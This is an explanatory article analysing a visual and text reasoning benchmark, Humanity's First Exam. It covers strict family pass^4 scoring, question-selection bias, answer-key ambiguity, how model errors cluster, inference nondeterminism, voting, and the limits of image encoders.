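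As of April 2026, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reported that models which reason before answering are generally more reliable, but that their reliability improves more slowly than their accuracy. It also reported that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways of reaching a solution. The underlying study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), ran each task five times on τ-bench and on GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing and handling files.

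The Princeton researchers, however, mean something different by reliability. In *New Paper*, a post about the study, they call their findings tentative and say they designed their measures so that higher accuracy would not automatically produce higher reliability. By contrast, a model that makes fewer mistakes will nearly always score higher on family pass^4. Slow progress on Princeton's measures is therefore no reason to expect slow progress on Humanity's First Exam.

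### Earlier tests that reword a question

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) keeps to one try but changes the question, varying the details of maths word problems while leaving the reasoning the same. A model that can work out how many apples are left when Anna starts with twelve should also manage when Omar starts with seventeen.

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) gives two common explanations for a drop in accuracy on the changed problems. The model may be sensitive to details that shouldn't matter, or it may have memorised the published problem and its answer. Memorisation is unlikely on Humanity's First Exam because Google DeepMind's team wrote new seeds, so a model that solves a seed and fails its variant is more likely to be sensitive to such details.

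Work from 2026 generalizes this finding. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reworded questions under strict checks that the meaning stayed the same. Models often answered the original correctly and failed a rewording, and in many cases did the reverse. In the reverse cases, a single-answer test would have recorded that the model lacked an ability it had. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that changes to the input account for a substantial share of the variation in scores, and concluded that nobody can infer from a model's average score how it handles such changes.

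*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) measures the problem. For each question, it estimates the fraction of equivalent wordings that a model answers correctly, then calculates the share of questions where that fraction reaches a required level. It compared four models whose accuracies on GSM8K, an older collection of school maths problems, were within 2.8 points of each other. Their shares of reliably answered questions differed by up to 11.1 points, with a 95 percent range of 8.6 to 13.7. The difference appeared only when models were required to answer nearly every wording correctly.

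The same study also weakens the complaint against ordinary scores. Across all the models it tested, ranking by accuracy and ranking by reliable share gave similar orders, with a Kendall rank correlation between 0.83 and 0.93, depending on the benchmark. Leaving ties aside, the two rankings agreed on roughly 91 to 97 percent of all pairs of models. Accuracy is a good guide to which of two models is more reliable when their scores are far apart, but a poor one when they are only a few points apart, which is the choice most buyers of leading models face.

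The choice of rewordings also affects the result. *LPDS* (2026) used a computer search to find variants that would be hard for a model while keeping the problem's logic intact. Every model made more errors on these variants than on the same number picked at random. Humanity's First Exam uses three variants per seed, a small sample of the possible ones, and adding more could only lower the chance of getting the whole family right. "Reliability floor" is therefore a slightly generous name for family pass^4, because a model's true floor, over every reasonable way of asking, can be lower than its score but not higher, apart from sampling error.

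### What testing both together adds

Kelly and colleagues combine these two lines of work in their exam. They list Allcock (2026) with τ-bench and τ²-bench among the few tests of repeated runs, and Luo and colleagues (2026) with GSM-Symbolic among the tests of changed questions. They claim to be the first to combine the two only for elementary tasks in text and images. That limit is necessary because τ-bench had already mixed repetition with rewording, at least in that its simulated customers phrased the same request differently each time. *BrainBench* (2026) also comes close to combining them. It put each of its commonsense questions to eight models ten times, reported the share answered correctly on all ten runs, and repeated the exercise in Chinese.

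The exam's main novelty is that it separates variation between prompts from variation between repeated tries at the same prompt. Each family has four prompts, and a model answers each one six times, which gives 24 answers.

A model might answer three prompts in a family correctly on every try but always get the fourth, a variant of the seed prompt, wrong. It would look perfectly reliable to a tester who repeated only the seed prompt. Asking all four prompts once would reveal the miss, but it could be bad luck, whereas six wrong answers in six tries would show that the model consistently fails on that prompt.

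A model that gets each of the four prompts right five times out of six would answer all four correctly 48 percent of the time if each were asked once, since (5/6)^4 is 0.48. About half of such tests would therefore show no errors. Repeating only the seed would show that the model sometimes fails, while the grid also shows that it fails equally often on the variants.

The main score discards this information. The model with one hopeless prompt gets a family pass^4 of 0, and the model with scattered slips gets about 1 percent (1/3 to the fourth power). These scores are nearly the same, although the first model needs to learn something new and the second needs to be more consistent at what it can already do. A reader needs the scores for individual prompts, or preferably the grids, to tell the two models apart.

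## The view that question choice and strict scoring produce much of the gap

A sceptic can argue that the exam's design produces much of the gap, even if every number on the leaderboard is correct. Google DeepMind chose questions that models had already got wrong, then scored them by a rule under which one wrong answer can remove most of the credit for a family. The exam is less than two weeks old and has drawn little published criticism, but most of this argument follows from the published design.

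Strict scoring can turn a small error rate into a large gap. If a model answered every prompt correctly 99 percent of the time, with independent tries, its family pass@4 would be practically 100 percent, but its family pass^4 would be 85 percent (0.99^16), a gap of 15 points. Almost any imperfect model will therefore have a Family Reliability Gap. The strict score is still reasonable for someone who needs sixteen right answers in a row. But ordinary accuracy (pass@1) ranks the top three models in the same order, so for them, at least, the strict score mainly magnifies a difference already visible in pass@1.

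### Questions chosen because models failed them

Every seed is in the exam because at least one panel model got it wrong and reviewers thought such a failure would look absurd. The share of wrong answers on the exam therefore doesn't indicate how often models are wrong in everyday use.

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a team collects 10,000 everyday questions. Five equally good models always answer 9,500 of them correctly, and answer the other 500 correctly nine times out of ten. Their error rate on the whole collection is 0.5 percent. If the team keeps only questions that produce at least one error in twenty answers, it drops all of the 9,500 and keeps about 88 percent of the 500 (1 − 0.9^20). On the remaining questions, the same models have an error rate of 10 percent, twenty times their rate on the whole collection.

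The rule also tends to select questions that models get wrong only occasionally, since one error in twenty answers is enough for a question to qualify. Those occasional errors widen the gap between "can solve" and "always solves".

Rojas warns that easy questions are "a narrow slice" of what people ask chatbots, but also applies Astra's 92 percent to someone checking a tax calculation or summarising a contract clause. The exam's questions, unlike that person's, were chosen because a model had got them wrong, so the score can't be applied to that person's use.

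Humanity's Last Exam raised the same problem in a more extreme form. Its organisers rejected any question that leading models could answer, while Humanity's First Exam filters questions much less strictly. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) says the rejections explain why the first results were so low, with GPT-4o at 2.7 percent.

Selection also affects the mix of subjects. In *A Human-Centered Critique of the Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, evaluatingevals points out that mathematics makes up 41 percent of the earlier exam, and asks whether that share reflects human intelligence or merely the contributors, their incentives and the need for answers a computer can check. One could ask the same about Humanity's First Exam, which gives constraint satisfaction six times the weight of reasoning about causes and hypotheticals, although nothing suggests that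 people need it six times as often.

The best reply is that the questions were selected using the errors of a panel of five older models, not the leaders' errors. If the panel's errors had been bad luck, or peculiar to those models, newer models should have made almost none. Instead, the five leaders got 2 to 4 percent of their answers wrong. The failures are real, though selection can explain why they are so common on the exam.

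Google DeepMind could measure the filter's effect by running the leaders on the candidate questions that the panel never missed. If the leaders never missed them either, the exam would have found most of the weak spots among the questions its writers thought of. If the leaders missed some, the filter would have discarded useful questions, and the remaining errors would be less unusual than the sceptic supposes.

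Another selection effect makes the leader's gap look too small. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the top score on a leaderboard tends to be too high, because noisy scores reflect luck as well as ability. The paper's corrections to the top score ranged from about 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points across 14 benchmarks. Astra's score of 92.4 percent is therefore probably a little too high, and its gap of 7.6 points, the smallest of the 18, is probably a little too small.

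### Whether the panel favours OpenAI

Google and Anthropic each had two models on the calibration panel, and OpenAI had one. Each model tried every candidate question four times, so Google and Anthropic each had eight chances to get a question wrong and so bring it into the exam, while OpenAI had four. The exam may therefore include more questions that Google's and Anthropic's models find difficult than questions that are difficult for OpenAI's models, which hold the first two places.

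Earlier research gives reason to take this view seriously. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used an algorithm to remove the questions that a chosen model answered easily from four collections of language questions. They repeated the filtering with 18 models, then tested all 18 on each filtered set. On one collection, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80 to 90 percent before filtering. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45 percent, compared with about 33 percent for guessing.

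The filtering also changed how the models ranked, in a way that depended on which model had done the filtering. When Phang and colleagues tested a model on questions filtered with its own base model, it usually fell several places and never rose. They saw signs of the same effect when people wrote questions to fool a particular model, which is closer to how Google DeepMind worked. In the later rounds of one such collection, most models did no better than guessing, but the targeted model did markedly worse. Phang and colleagues had only two such collections to study and drew no firm conclusion.

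These experiments suggest that the bias is worst when a single model does the filtering, when the tested model shares its base with the filtering model, and when every model scores close to chance on the filtered questions. Humanity's First Exam used five models from three companies to filter its questions, and its leading models answer nearly every question correctly. Phang and colleagues suggest using a varied group of models to reduce the bias. The exam's panel is varied but lopsided, so some bias could remain.

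The size of this imbalance depends on how often the models make the error. A question that only one company's models get wrong, and only one time in ten, has a 57 percent chance of entering the exam if the company is Google (1 − 0.9^8) and a 34 percent chance if it is OpenAI (1 − 0.9^4). If the models get it wrong half the time, the chances are 99.6 and 94 percent, and the imbalance almost disappears. For very rare errors, the question is about twice as likely to enter the exam if the company is Google.

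A twofold imbalance could change the gaps considerably. Carbon loses the equivalent of about 27 families and Astra about 10. Suppose every family Carbon fails and Astra passes reflects a weakness found only in Google's models, and the panel let in twice as many of these as it should have. Counting those families at half weight shrinks Astra's lead over Carbon from about 12 points to 7 if Carbon also fails everything Astra fails, or to 3 if they share no failures. The same calculation for Claude Fable 5.2 leaves it 7 to 11 points behind Astra instead of 19.

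Astra stays ahead throughout, even though these assumptions are close to the worst case. Models from different companies probably share many weak spots, and the panel's makeup matters much less for those. The bias could be larger only if Google's and Anthropic's panel models also made more errors per try than OpenAI's. That is possible, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model.

*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) offers some reassurance. It describes a benchmark of questions that draw biased answers out of models. Its makers also selected questions by how badly models did on them. When they varied how badly a model had to do for a question to qualify, the ranking of the models hardly changed. But they didn't vary which models they used to select the questions, which is the issue here.

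Google DeepMind could check for bias with records it should already have. It could compare OpenAI with Google using only the families whose seeds an Anthropic panel model got wrong. Those seeds met the error requirement regardless of how the OpenAI and Google models answered, so neither company has an advantage on them. If Astra's lead over Carbon were much smaller on those families than on the whole exam, the panel would be the likely cause. Google DeepMind could compare OpenAI with Anthropic in the same way, using the seeds that Google's panel models got wrong. Each comparison would use fewer than 136 families, so only a large bias would show up clearly.

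The public contest could introduce a new bias. Many entrants will presumably look for failures in whichever model they use most. If most of them use the same company's model, the next version of the exam will over-represent that model's weak spots.

### The comparison with people

The human raters in Faisal's account averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt, while the five leading models scored 96 to 98 percent on pass@1. The models appear to be better than people at questions that Google DeepMind chose because people find them easy.

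The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the raters' average is for the 136 seeds and the models' scores are for all 544 prompts. The seeds may be harder for models than the variants, since the seeds are the questions that the panel got wrong. Even if all of Astra's 72 or so wrong answers had been on seeds, it would have answered 91.2 percent of its 816 seed attempts correctly, slightly more than the raters. The fifth-placed model could have scored below the raters on seeds. Its pass@1 of 96 percent means about 131 wrong answers, and if all of them were on seeds, its accuracy there would be 84 percent.

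The selection of questions also favours the raters. At least three of the four raters got each seed right, so their average could not have been below 75 percent. If they were equally likely to slip on any question, an average of 90.8 percent after this filter implies about 87 percent before it, and a new group of raters would probably score closer to 87. The models faced the opposite filter, because a seed could enter only if a model had failed it.

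Nobody has published a family pass^4 for people. If each answer had an independent 90.8 percent chance of being right, a person would get all sixteen answers in a family right only 21 percent of the time (0.908^16), not much better than the weakest model on the leaderboard. This illustrates how harsh the scoring is, but it isn't an estimate of how people would do, because someone who has just counted the mugs will repeat the answer from memory, so their four tries wouldn't be independent. If people always repeated their first answer but made independent errors on the four prompts, they would pass 68 percent of families (0.908^4). If they also got all four prompts in a family right or wrong together, they would pass 90.8 percent.

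The true figure could be anywhere in that range, or higher for careful people. A proper test would give the same people all four prompts on several occasions, far enough apart for them to forget their answers. Until someone does this, we can't say whether Astra's 92.4 percent is above or below the human level.

Kelly and colleagues argue that models are too inconsistent for people to rely on, which doesn't require people to be perfect. They describe the tasks as ones that "a majority of humans can complete". We already hold tools to a higher standard than people. A pocket calculator that was right 97.8 percent of the time would be too unreliable to use, although few people could match it at long division. A company may also run one model millions of times without anyone looking at most of the answers, whereas a person who is unsure of a count can count again.

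However, the raters' results weaken the exam's popular appeal. It is misleading to present the failed questions as ones anyone would get right, because one of the four raters probably made mistakes on more than a third of the seeds.

### Wrong answer keys and ambiguous pictures

Some of the errors counted against the models may be mistakes in the exam's answer key. If the official answer to a prompt is wrong, every model that answers correctly loses the whole family. A filter that selects for failures will also keep all such questions, because the panel will appear to get them wrong every time. If 1 percent of the candidate questions had a wrong answer key and the filter admitted 30 percent of the sound ones, questions with wrong keys would make up about 3 percent of those that passed.

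The human check should have removed most of these, since three raters would have had to make the same mistake as the answer key. It is less effective against ambiguity. If a question has two equally natural readings, the chance that at least three of four raters choose the official one, and the question survives, is 5 in 16, or about 31 percent. Phang and colleagues found that filtering with strong models selected questions on which human annotators disagreed, and they thought that using several models as filters wouldn't fix this. Faisal describes the human check only for the seeds. The other 408 prompts need answer keys too, and changing the objects or layout of a picture can easily introduce a new ambiguity.

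The models' high ceiling scores limit how many answer keys can be wrong. If family pass@4 is read strictly, as requiring a correct answer to each of the four prompts, the five leading models have matched nearly every key several times. A key could then be wrong only if all five had repeatedly made the same mistake as its author, which is implausible for more than a few prompts.

On the lenient reading, up to three of a family's four keys could be wrong without lowering the ceiling, since one correct answer is enough. But Astra lost the equivalent of about ten families under strict scoring, so wrong keys can have spoiled at most about ten, unless Astra's answers happened to match the wrong keys. Ten would account for everything Astra lost, but for only about 10 of Carbon's 27 lost families and 10 of Fable's 36. Wrong keys can't explain most of the gap for any model below Carbon.

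Ambiguity is harder to rule out. Suppose a model reads an ambiguous question one way on half its tries and the other way on the rest. It will match the answer key at least once in four tries 94 percent of the time, but on all four tries only 6 percent of the time. A model that can do a task but does it unreliably could get the same scores. The published mug question, for example, asks about mugs "in the forefront", and a model could draw that line in different places on different tries. Near-perfect ceilings are therefore no evidence against ambiguity. Astra's result is better evidence, because it consistently gave the expected answer on more than nine families in ten. Any practical limit on the score can't be far below 92 percent.

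Wording can also affect the order of models that are close together. *BenchMarker* (2026) compared ten models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, with and without the badly written questions. Models moved by up to two places, the distance between Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon. Removing the same number of questions at random moved them less.

Marking can cause a similar problem. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) warns that a benchmark that accepts only exact matches to the official answer may rank models by how well they follow the required format instead of by ability. The neon-sign question asks for colours separated by semicolons. If the exam's marker is that strict, a model that separates the right colours with commas gets no credit, and one such slip in sixteen answers fails the family. That would be fair in constraint satisfaction, which tests whether models follow instructions,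 but in colour identification it would count a formatting error as a failure to identify the colours.

After the release of Humanity's Last Exam, its organisers held a public review to correct the questions, as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* describes. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) also cites a systematic revision called HLE-Verified. A similar review of the 112 public prompts in Humanity's First Exam would help, but it couldn't rule out faults in the other 432. If 12 of the 544 prompts were faulty, there would be about a 6 percent chance that none of them was public. If those 12 were in different families, they could lower every model's score by almost 9 points.

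Google DeepMind could run a better check with the raters' answers, without publishing any more questions. The 50 or so seeds on which one rater probably made a mistake are the most likely to be ambiguous or harder to see. If the leading models' errors fall mostly in those families, the sceptic would have a strong case that unclear questions cause much of the gap. Frequent errors in the other families would be much harder to attribute to the exam.

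## Whether the failures are random slips or repeated weak spots

GPT-6.2 Astra got about 72 of its 3,264 answers wrong. These errors could be random slips, with a small chance of error on every question. Or Astra could have weak spots, a few questions that it often gets wrong while answering the rest correctly every time. A user can catch a random slip by asking again, but if the question is a weak spot, the model may repeat the same wrong answer each time.

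### What random slips would produce

If Astra had a 97.8 percent chance of answering any prompt correctly, and each answer were independent, it would get all sixteen answers in a family right 70 percent of the time (0.978^16). Its actual score was 92.4 percent. The table repeats the calculation for the next two models, using the pass@1 figures that Faisal reports. It shows their actual scores as ranges because they can only be estimated within limits from the top five's average.

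| Model | pass@1 | Family pass^4 if errors were random slips | Actual family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 85.4–92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 81.9–87.8% |

All three scored at least 20 points higher than they would have if their failures were random slips. Gemini 4 Carbon scored at least 8 points higher. Kelly and colleagues put the top five models' pass@1 between 96 and 98 percent. At that rate, Carbon would have scored at most about 72 percent if its failures were random, but it scored 80.5.

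Astra's main score is 22 points above the prediction, and luck can't explain a difference that large. If every answer carried an equal risk of error, the score would typically vary by about 3 points from one run of the exam to the next. Astra's errors must therefore fall in fewer families than chance would put them in. As a result, strict scoring lowers scores less in practice than the formula for independent errors suggests. That formula predicts a Family Reliability Gap of about 30 points for Astra, but the actual gap is 7.6.

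### How many families contain the errors

Astra lost about 10.3 families' worth of credit, so its errors fall in 11 to 15 families. That range holds if Kelly and colleagues multiply the standard estimates for a family's four prompts, so that a single wrong answer removes two thirds of the family's credit.

The number of errors narrows this range a little further. For simplicity, suppose that each affected family has either one error or so many that it loses practically all its credit. Only five combinations add up to the right loss:

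| Families with errors | Families with one error | Families losing everything | Average errors in each family losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2 | 9 | 7.8 |
| 12 | 5 | 7 | 9.6 |
| 13 | 8 | 5 | 12.8 |
| 14 | 11 | 3 | 20.3 |
| 15 | 14 | 1 | 58 |

The last row is impossible, because a family has only 24 answers. That leaves 11 to 14 families, with an average of five to seven wrong answers in each. If family pass@4 requires a correct answer to each of the four prompts, Astra's 100 percent means that it got no prompt wrong more than three times out of six. No family can then have more than 12 errors, so only the first two rows are possible. Allowing some families to have two or three errors doesn't change these limits.

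If 72 errors were scattered at random, they would affect about 56 families. At most eleven of Astra's errors were the only one in their family, so most of them don't look like random slips. In at least 122 families, Astra got all 24 answers right.

These figures assume that the estimates were multiplied, which fits the paper's result because a loss of 10⅓ families gives exactly 92.4 percent. Kelly and colleagues could also have calculated the score by using the same four of the six runs for all four prompts. A family with an error would still lose at least two thirds of its credit, but several errors in the same run would lose it no more than one would. The upper limit would then be 15 families instead of 14, so the errors would still cluster.

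The same limits are wider for Sol and Neon because their exact scores aren't known. Sol's roughly 88 errors fall in 11 to 29 families, while random slips would have been spread across about 65. Neon's 104 errors fall in 17 to 36 families, compared with about 73 for random slips.

### Weak spots that fail only some of the time

A model's errors can cluster on certain prompts even if it sometimes answers those prompts correctly. On the strict reading of family pass@4, with at most three errors on any prompt, Astra's 72 errors must involve at least 24 prompts and at most about 38. It was wrong between a third and half of the time on those prompts. It is thus fairly predictable which prompts Astra will have trouble with, but the result of any given try at one of them is close to a coin toss. A question with two natural readings could produce the same pattern, so some of these weak spots may be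 flaws in the exam rather than the model.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer a way to measure how consistent errors are. They split a model's error into bias, the part that repeats from run to run, and variance, the part that changes. Their main calculations use the probabilities a model gives to each possible answer, but a simpler version works for answers marked right or wrong. If a model gets a prompt wrong a fraction q of the time, its error divides into

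q = q² + q(1 − q),

where q² is the consistent part and q(1 − q) the inconsistent part. If the model always gets the prompt wrong, all of the error is consistent. If it is wrong half the time, the two parts are equal.

If Astra slipped at random 2.2 percent of the time on every prompt, 98 percent of its error would be inconsistent. On the strict reading, the possible combinations give an observed inconsistent share of between about half and two thirds, although measuring it from six answers per prompt slightly understates it. On the lenient reading, where one correct answer anywhere in the family counts as solving it, Astra could have failed about a dozen prompts on every try, and almost all of its error could be consistent.

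Hägele and colleagues applied their version to multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, to repairing real software, and to questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025, and the Qwen3 family, whose models share a design but differ in size.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. On easy questions, the remaining errors became more consistent as the models grew. On the hardest ones, they became less consistent or stayed about the same, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI's failures at complex work are more likely to look like accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

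The result for easy questions is the relevant one here, and it fits the leaderboard. If progress removes random slips on easy tasks faster than it removes weak spots, the best models' remaining errors should fall in a few families, as Astra's do. The earlier comparison of Luna and Sol at diagnosing faults also fits, since the stronger model mostly gained by being more consistent on cases that both could solve. But this evidence is only suggestive. The largest Qwen3 model in the experiment had 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is small by current standards. The questions were also text-only, and "easy" meant that a model needed relatively little reasoning to answer them.

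Longer reasoning went with less consistent errors in every setting. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were markedly less consistent. Raising the reasoning budget, which sets how much a model may think, improved accuracy and in most cases made errors slightly more consistent. So when a model happens to reason for longer than usual, it may be a sign that the model is struggling, even though a higher budget generally helps.

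### Why the same question gets different answers

Most of the variation probably comes from sampling, the random choice of each token (a word or part of a word) as the model writes. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and a different choice early on can change the whole approach. In one run it might count the mugs from left to right, and in another list them by colour and miss one that is half hidden. Both approaches will usually give the same number if every mug is easy for the model to detect, but the answer depends on the approach if the half-hidden mug is hard to detect.

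With this randomness (the "temperature") set to zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so the same question should get the same answer. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He showed that it often doesn't. He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large Qwen3 model at temperature zero and got 80 distinct responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

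The differences begin with rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

He found that the answers vary because the amount of work given to the chip varies. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums. A person's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Many engineers had blamed chips that do many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order. He ruled this out because the same chip given exactly the same work produces exactly the same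 numbers.

He rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition stayed the same for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new method was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 with the first version of the new method, and 42 after a further improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of this method for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

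*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the number and type of chips can also change answers. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, where a tiny early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought and final answer. At temperature zero, rounding can change which token is chosen only if two candidates are nearly tied, so it should mostly matter where the model is already uncertain.

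Removing all this variation would make models repeatable but not necessarily more accurate. If Astra gave one fixed answer to each prompt, it would get that prompt right every time or wrong every time. Its Family Reliability Gap would disappear on the strict reading, but it would still make errors. If the fixed answers were right as often as the sampled ones are now, the 12-family combination in the table implies a score of about 95 percent on both family pass^4 and family pass@4. That is less than three points above Astra's current family pass^4 and five points below its current family pass@4.

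### Variation between versions of a question

Changes in wording or layout are a separate cause of inconsistency, because they change the question. A model with no randomness could still count the mugs correctly in one picture and miscount them in another.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes a similar distinction for test scores as a whole. It defines prediction noise as the variation from asking a model the same questions again, and data noise as the variation from using a different but equally good set of questions. Together they make up the total noise. Averaging results over repeated attempts at each question reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

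The variants within a family can show whether a model has trouble with the whole task or just with one picture or phrase. On the strict reading, the published totals give a partial answer for Astra. The families that lose all their credit average 8 to 10 errors each, with no more than three on any prompt, so the errors must typically involve about three or more of the four prompts. That looks like trouble with the task, since a single awkward wording would affect only one prompt. On the lenient reading, one prompt that Astra always fails could account for most of a family's errors.

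### What would fix each kind of failure

The simplest remedy for inconsistent errors is voting, which means asking the question several times and keeping the most common answer. Voting works only if the model gives the right answer more often than any other. The table shows how likely the vote is to be right, assuming that answers are independent and all the wrong answers are the same.

| Chance that one answer is right | 3 votes | 5 votes | 11 votes |
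|---|---|---|---|
| 83% (5 in 6) | 93% | 96% | 99.5% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |

At 40 percent accuracy, voting makes the result worse if the wrong answers are all the same, because that answer usually gets the most votes. If the wrong answers differ, the right one can win without a majority. For example, suppose a model looking at four mugs counts four 40 percent of the time, three 30 percent of the time and five 30 percent of the time. The more votes it takes, the more likely four is to win.

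Hägele and colleagues tested a method similar to voting. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in a science test, then averaged the probabilities it gave to each option across groups of up to 32 answers. The consistent part of the error didn't change, but the inconsistent part fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, so a group of ten had about a tenth of the original variance.

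Voting could greatly improve the exam's main score for a model that slips occasionally. A model that gets each prompt in a family right five times out of six will give sixteen correct answers in a row only 5 percent of the time. With a vote of five on each answer, it would succeed 56 percent of the time, and with a vote of eleven, 93 percent. A vote of eleven requires eleven times as much computation.

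Astra's weak spots would be harder to fix this way. In the 12-family combination, it is right about 60 percent of the time in the seven worst families. If its wrong answers were all the same, it would need roughly 150 votes per answer to pass such a family nine times out of ten. It would need fewer if its wrong answers varied, but the published scores don't show whether they do. Six answers are also too few to be sure that the right answer is the most common. A model that is right only 40 percent of the time will get at least three out of six right on 46 percent of such prompts.

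Even when voting can't find the right answer, disagreement among the answers can show that something is wrong. If a model is right half the time, four answers to the same question will disagree at least 87 percent of the time, and a program could then pass the question to a person. If a model always makes the same mistake, its answers will agree, so comparing them won't reveal the problem. Its developer has to improve the skill itself, for instance through further training, or give the model a tool without the same weakness.

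Google DeepMind could show which remedy suits each model by publishing how many of the six answers to each prompt were right and how often the wrong answers matched. This wouldn't reveal any private prompts. Outsiders can run the 112 public prompts as often as they like, and 30 answers to each would separate occasional slips from frequent failures much better than six. But the public prompts probably include at most a few of Astra's weak spots, because they make up only a fifth of the exam and all of Astra's errors fall in about a dozen families.

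## Whether the failures are mainly failures of sight

Kelly and colleagues attribute 73 percent of the exam's wrong answers to errors in visual perception. Rojas reports that misjudging a position, direction or path accounts for 31 percent of wrong answers, the largest group, and miscounting objects for another 23 percent. That leaves 19 percent for other visual errors, such as mistaking a colour, and 27 percent for non-visual errors.

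The 73 percent sounds more decisive than it is, because 58 percent of the prompts contain an image. A model that slipped equally often on everything would make about 58 percent of its errors on those prompts. Error rates are a fairer comparison. The 316 image prompts produced at least 73 percent of the errors and the 228 text prompts at most 27 percent, so models got image prompts wrong at least

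(73/316) / (27/228) ≈ 1.95

times as often. The true ratio is higher if some of the other errors, such as a wrong sum, also occurred on image prompts. On an exam with equal numbers of image and text prompts, the same rates would make 66 percent of the errors visual.

If the 73 percent covers all 18 models, it mostly describes the weaker ones, because they made most of the errors. The last-placed model scored 18.6 percent, so it must have given at least 210 or so wrong answers, about three times as many as GPT-6.2 Astra. The percentage could be different for Astra's errors alone.

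Visual errors are also hard to separate from other errors. A model that answers "5" instead of "4" when counting steamless mugs may have overlooked a wisp of steam, counted one mug twice or included a mug at the back. Overlooking the steam is clearly an error of sight. Counting a mug twice is more like losing one's place, and including the one at the back may only be a different reading of "in the forefront".

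### Why more thinking helps little

Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks. The small gain is more likely due to how models take in pictures than to scores already near the maximum, because models got image prompts wrong about twice as often and so had more room to improve on them.

A language model works with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Each token of text has its own vector, and a component called an encoder turns a picture into vectors that the model can process alongside the text. Companies publish little about the encoders in their leading models, but many known designs descend from the Vision Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2020. A typical one works like this:

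1. The software shrinks the picture if it is larger than the model accepts.
2. It cuts the picture into small squares called patches. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches of 16 by 16 pixels.
3. Each patch consists of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The encoder multiplies these numbers by a matrix it learned in training and adds a vector for the patch's position. If x is the list of pixel values, E the matrix and p the position vector, the patch's vector is Ex + p.
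4. Further layers combine information from different patches, so that the vector for one bit of rim can also reflect the rest of the mug.
5. Many designs then merge neighbouring vectors to save computation. Merging them in fours would leave 1,024 vectors for the whole picture.

Detail can disappear at several of these steps. If the software shrinks a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000, a wisp of steam eight pixels wide shrinks to two. Merging vectors can blur two small objects that lie close together. Training can also lead an encoder to drop detail, because many encoders learn by matching pictures with captions. A caption such as "coffee mugs on a counter" fits the picture whichever mugs are steaming, so the encoder can match the two without recording which ones are.

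Reasoning can't recover a detail that the vectors don't contain. If a picture with four steamless mugs and a picture with five produce exactly the same vectors, the model has the same probability p of answering "four" for both. It is right with probability p on the first and at most 1 − p on the second, so its average accuracy on the two can't exceed 50 percent. Longer reasoning may change p, but it can't raise that limit.

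Identical vectors are an extreme case, and they probably don't explain most of Astra's errors. On the strict reading of family pass@4, Astra got every prompt right at least three times out of six. If it had been guessing between two answers on 18 image prompts, the chance of doing that on all 18 would have been about 1 in 2,000. The vectors therefore probably contained enough information to favour the right answer, but not enough for the model to find it every time.

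Older models had a similar problem. In *Vision Language Models Are Blind* (2024), Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues showed that that year's leading models often misjudged whether two circles overlapped or how many times two lines crossed. The encoders they examined had kept enough information to solve these tasks, but the language models failed to use it.

Poor image reading can also make a model's answers inconsistent. An image encoder normally makes no random choices, so the same picture produces practically the same vectors on every try. But if a model is counting the steaming mugs in a picture and the vectors leave it unclear whether one mug is steaming, random sampling may lead the model to count that mug on one try and leave it out on the next.

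### Five words on a neon sign

The sign question, which asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, shows how many things have to go right.

The model first has to find the five words and put them in the right order. It then needs the third letter of each, but a model often handles a common word as one or two tokens rather than as a string of letters. It may recognise "COFFEE" on a sign at once and still have to work out that the third letter is an F. Because the colour is only in the picture, the model also has to find the patches that show that F rather than the identical one beside it.

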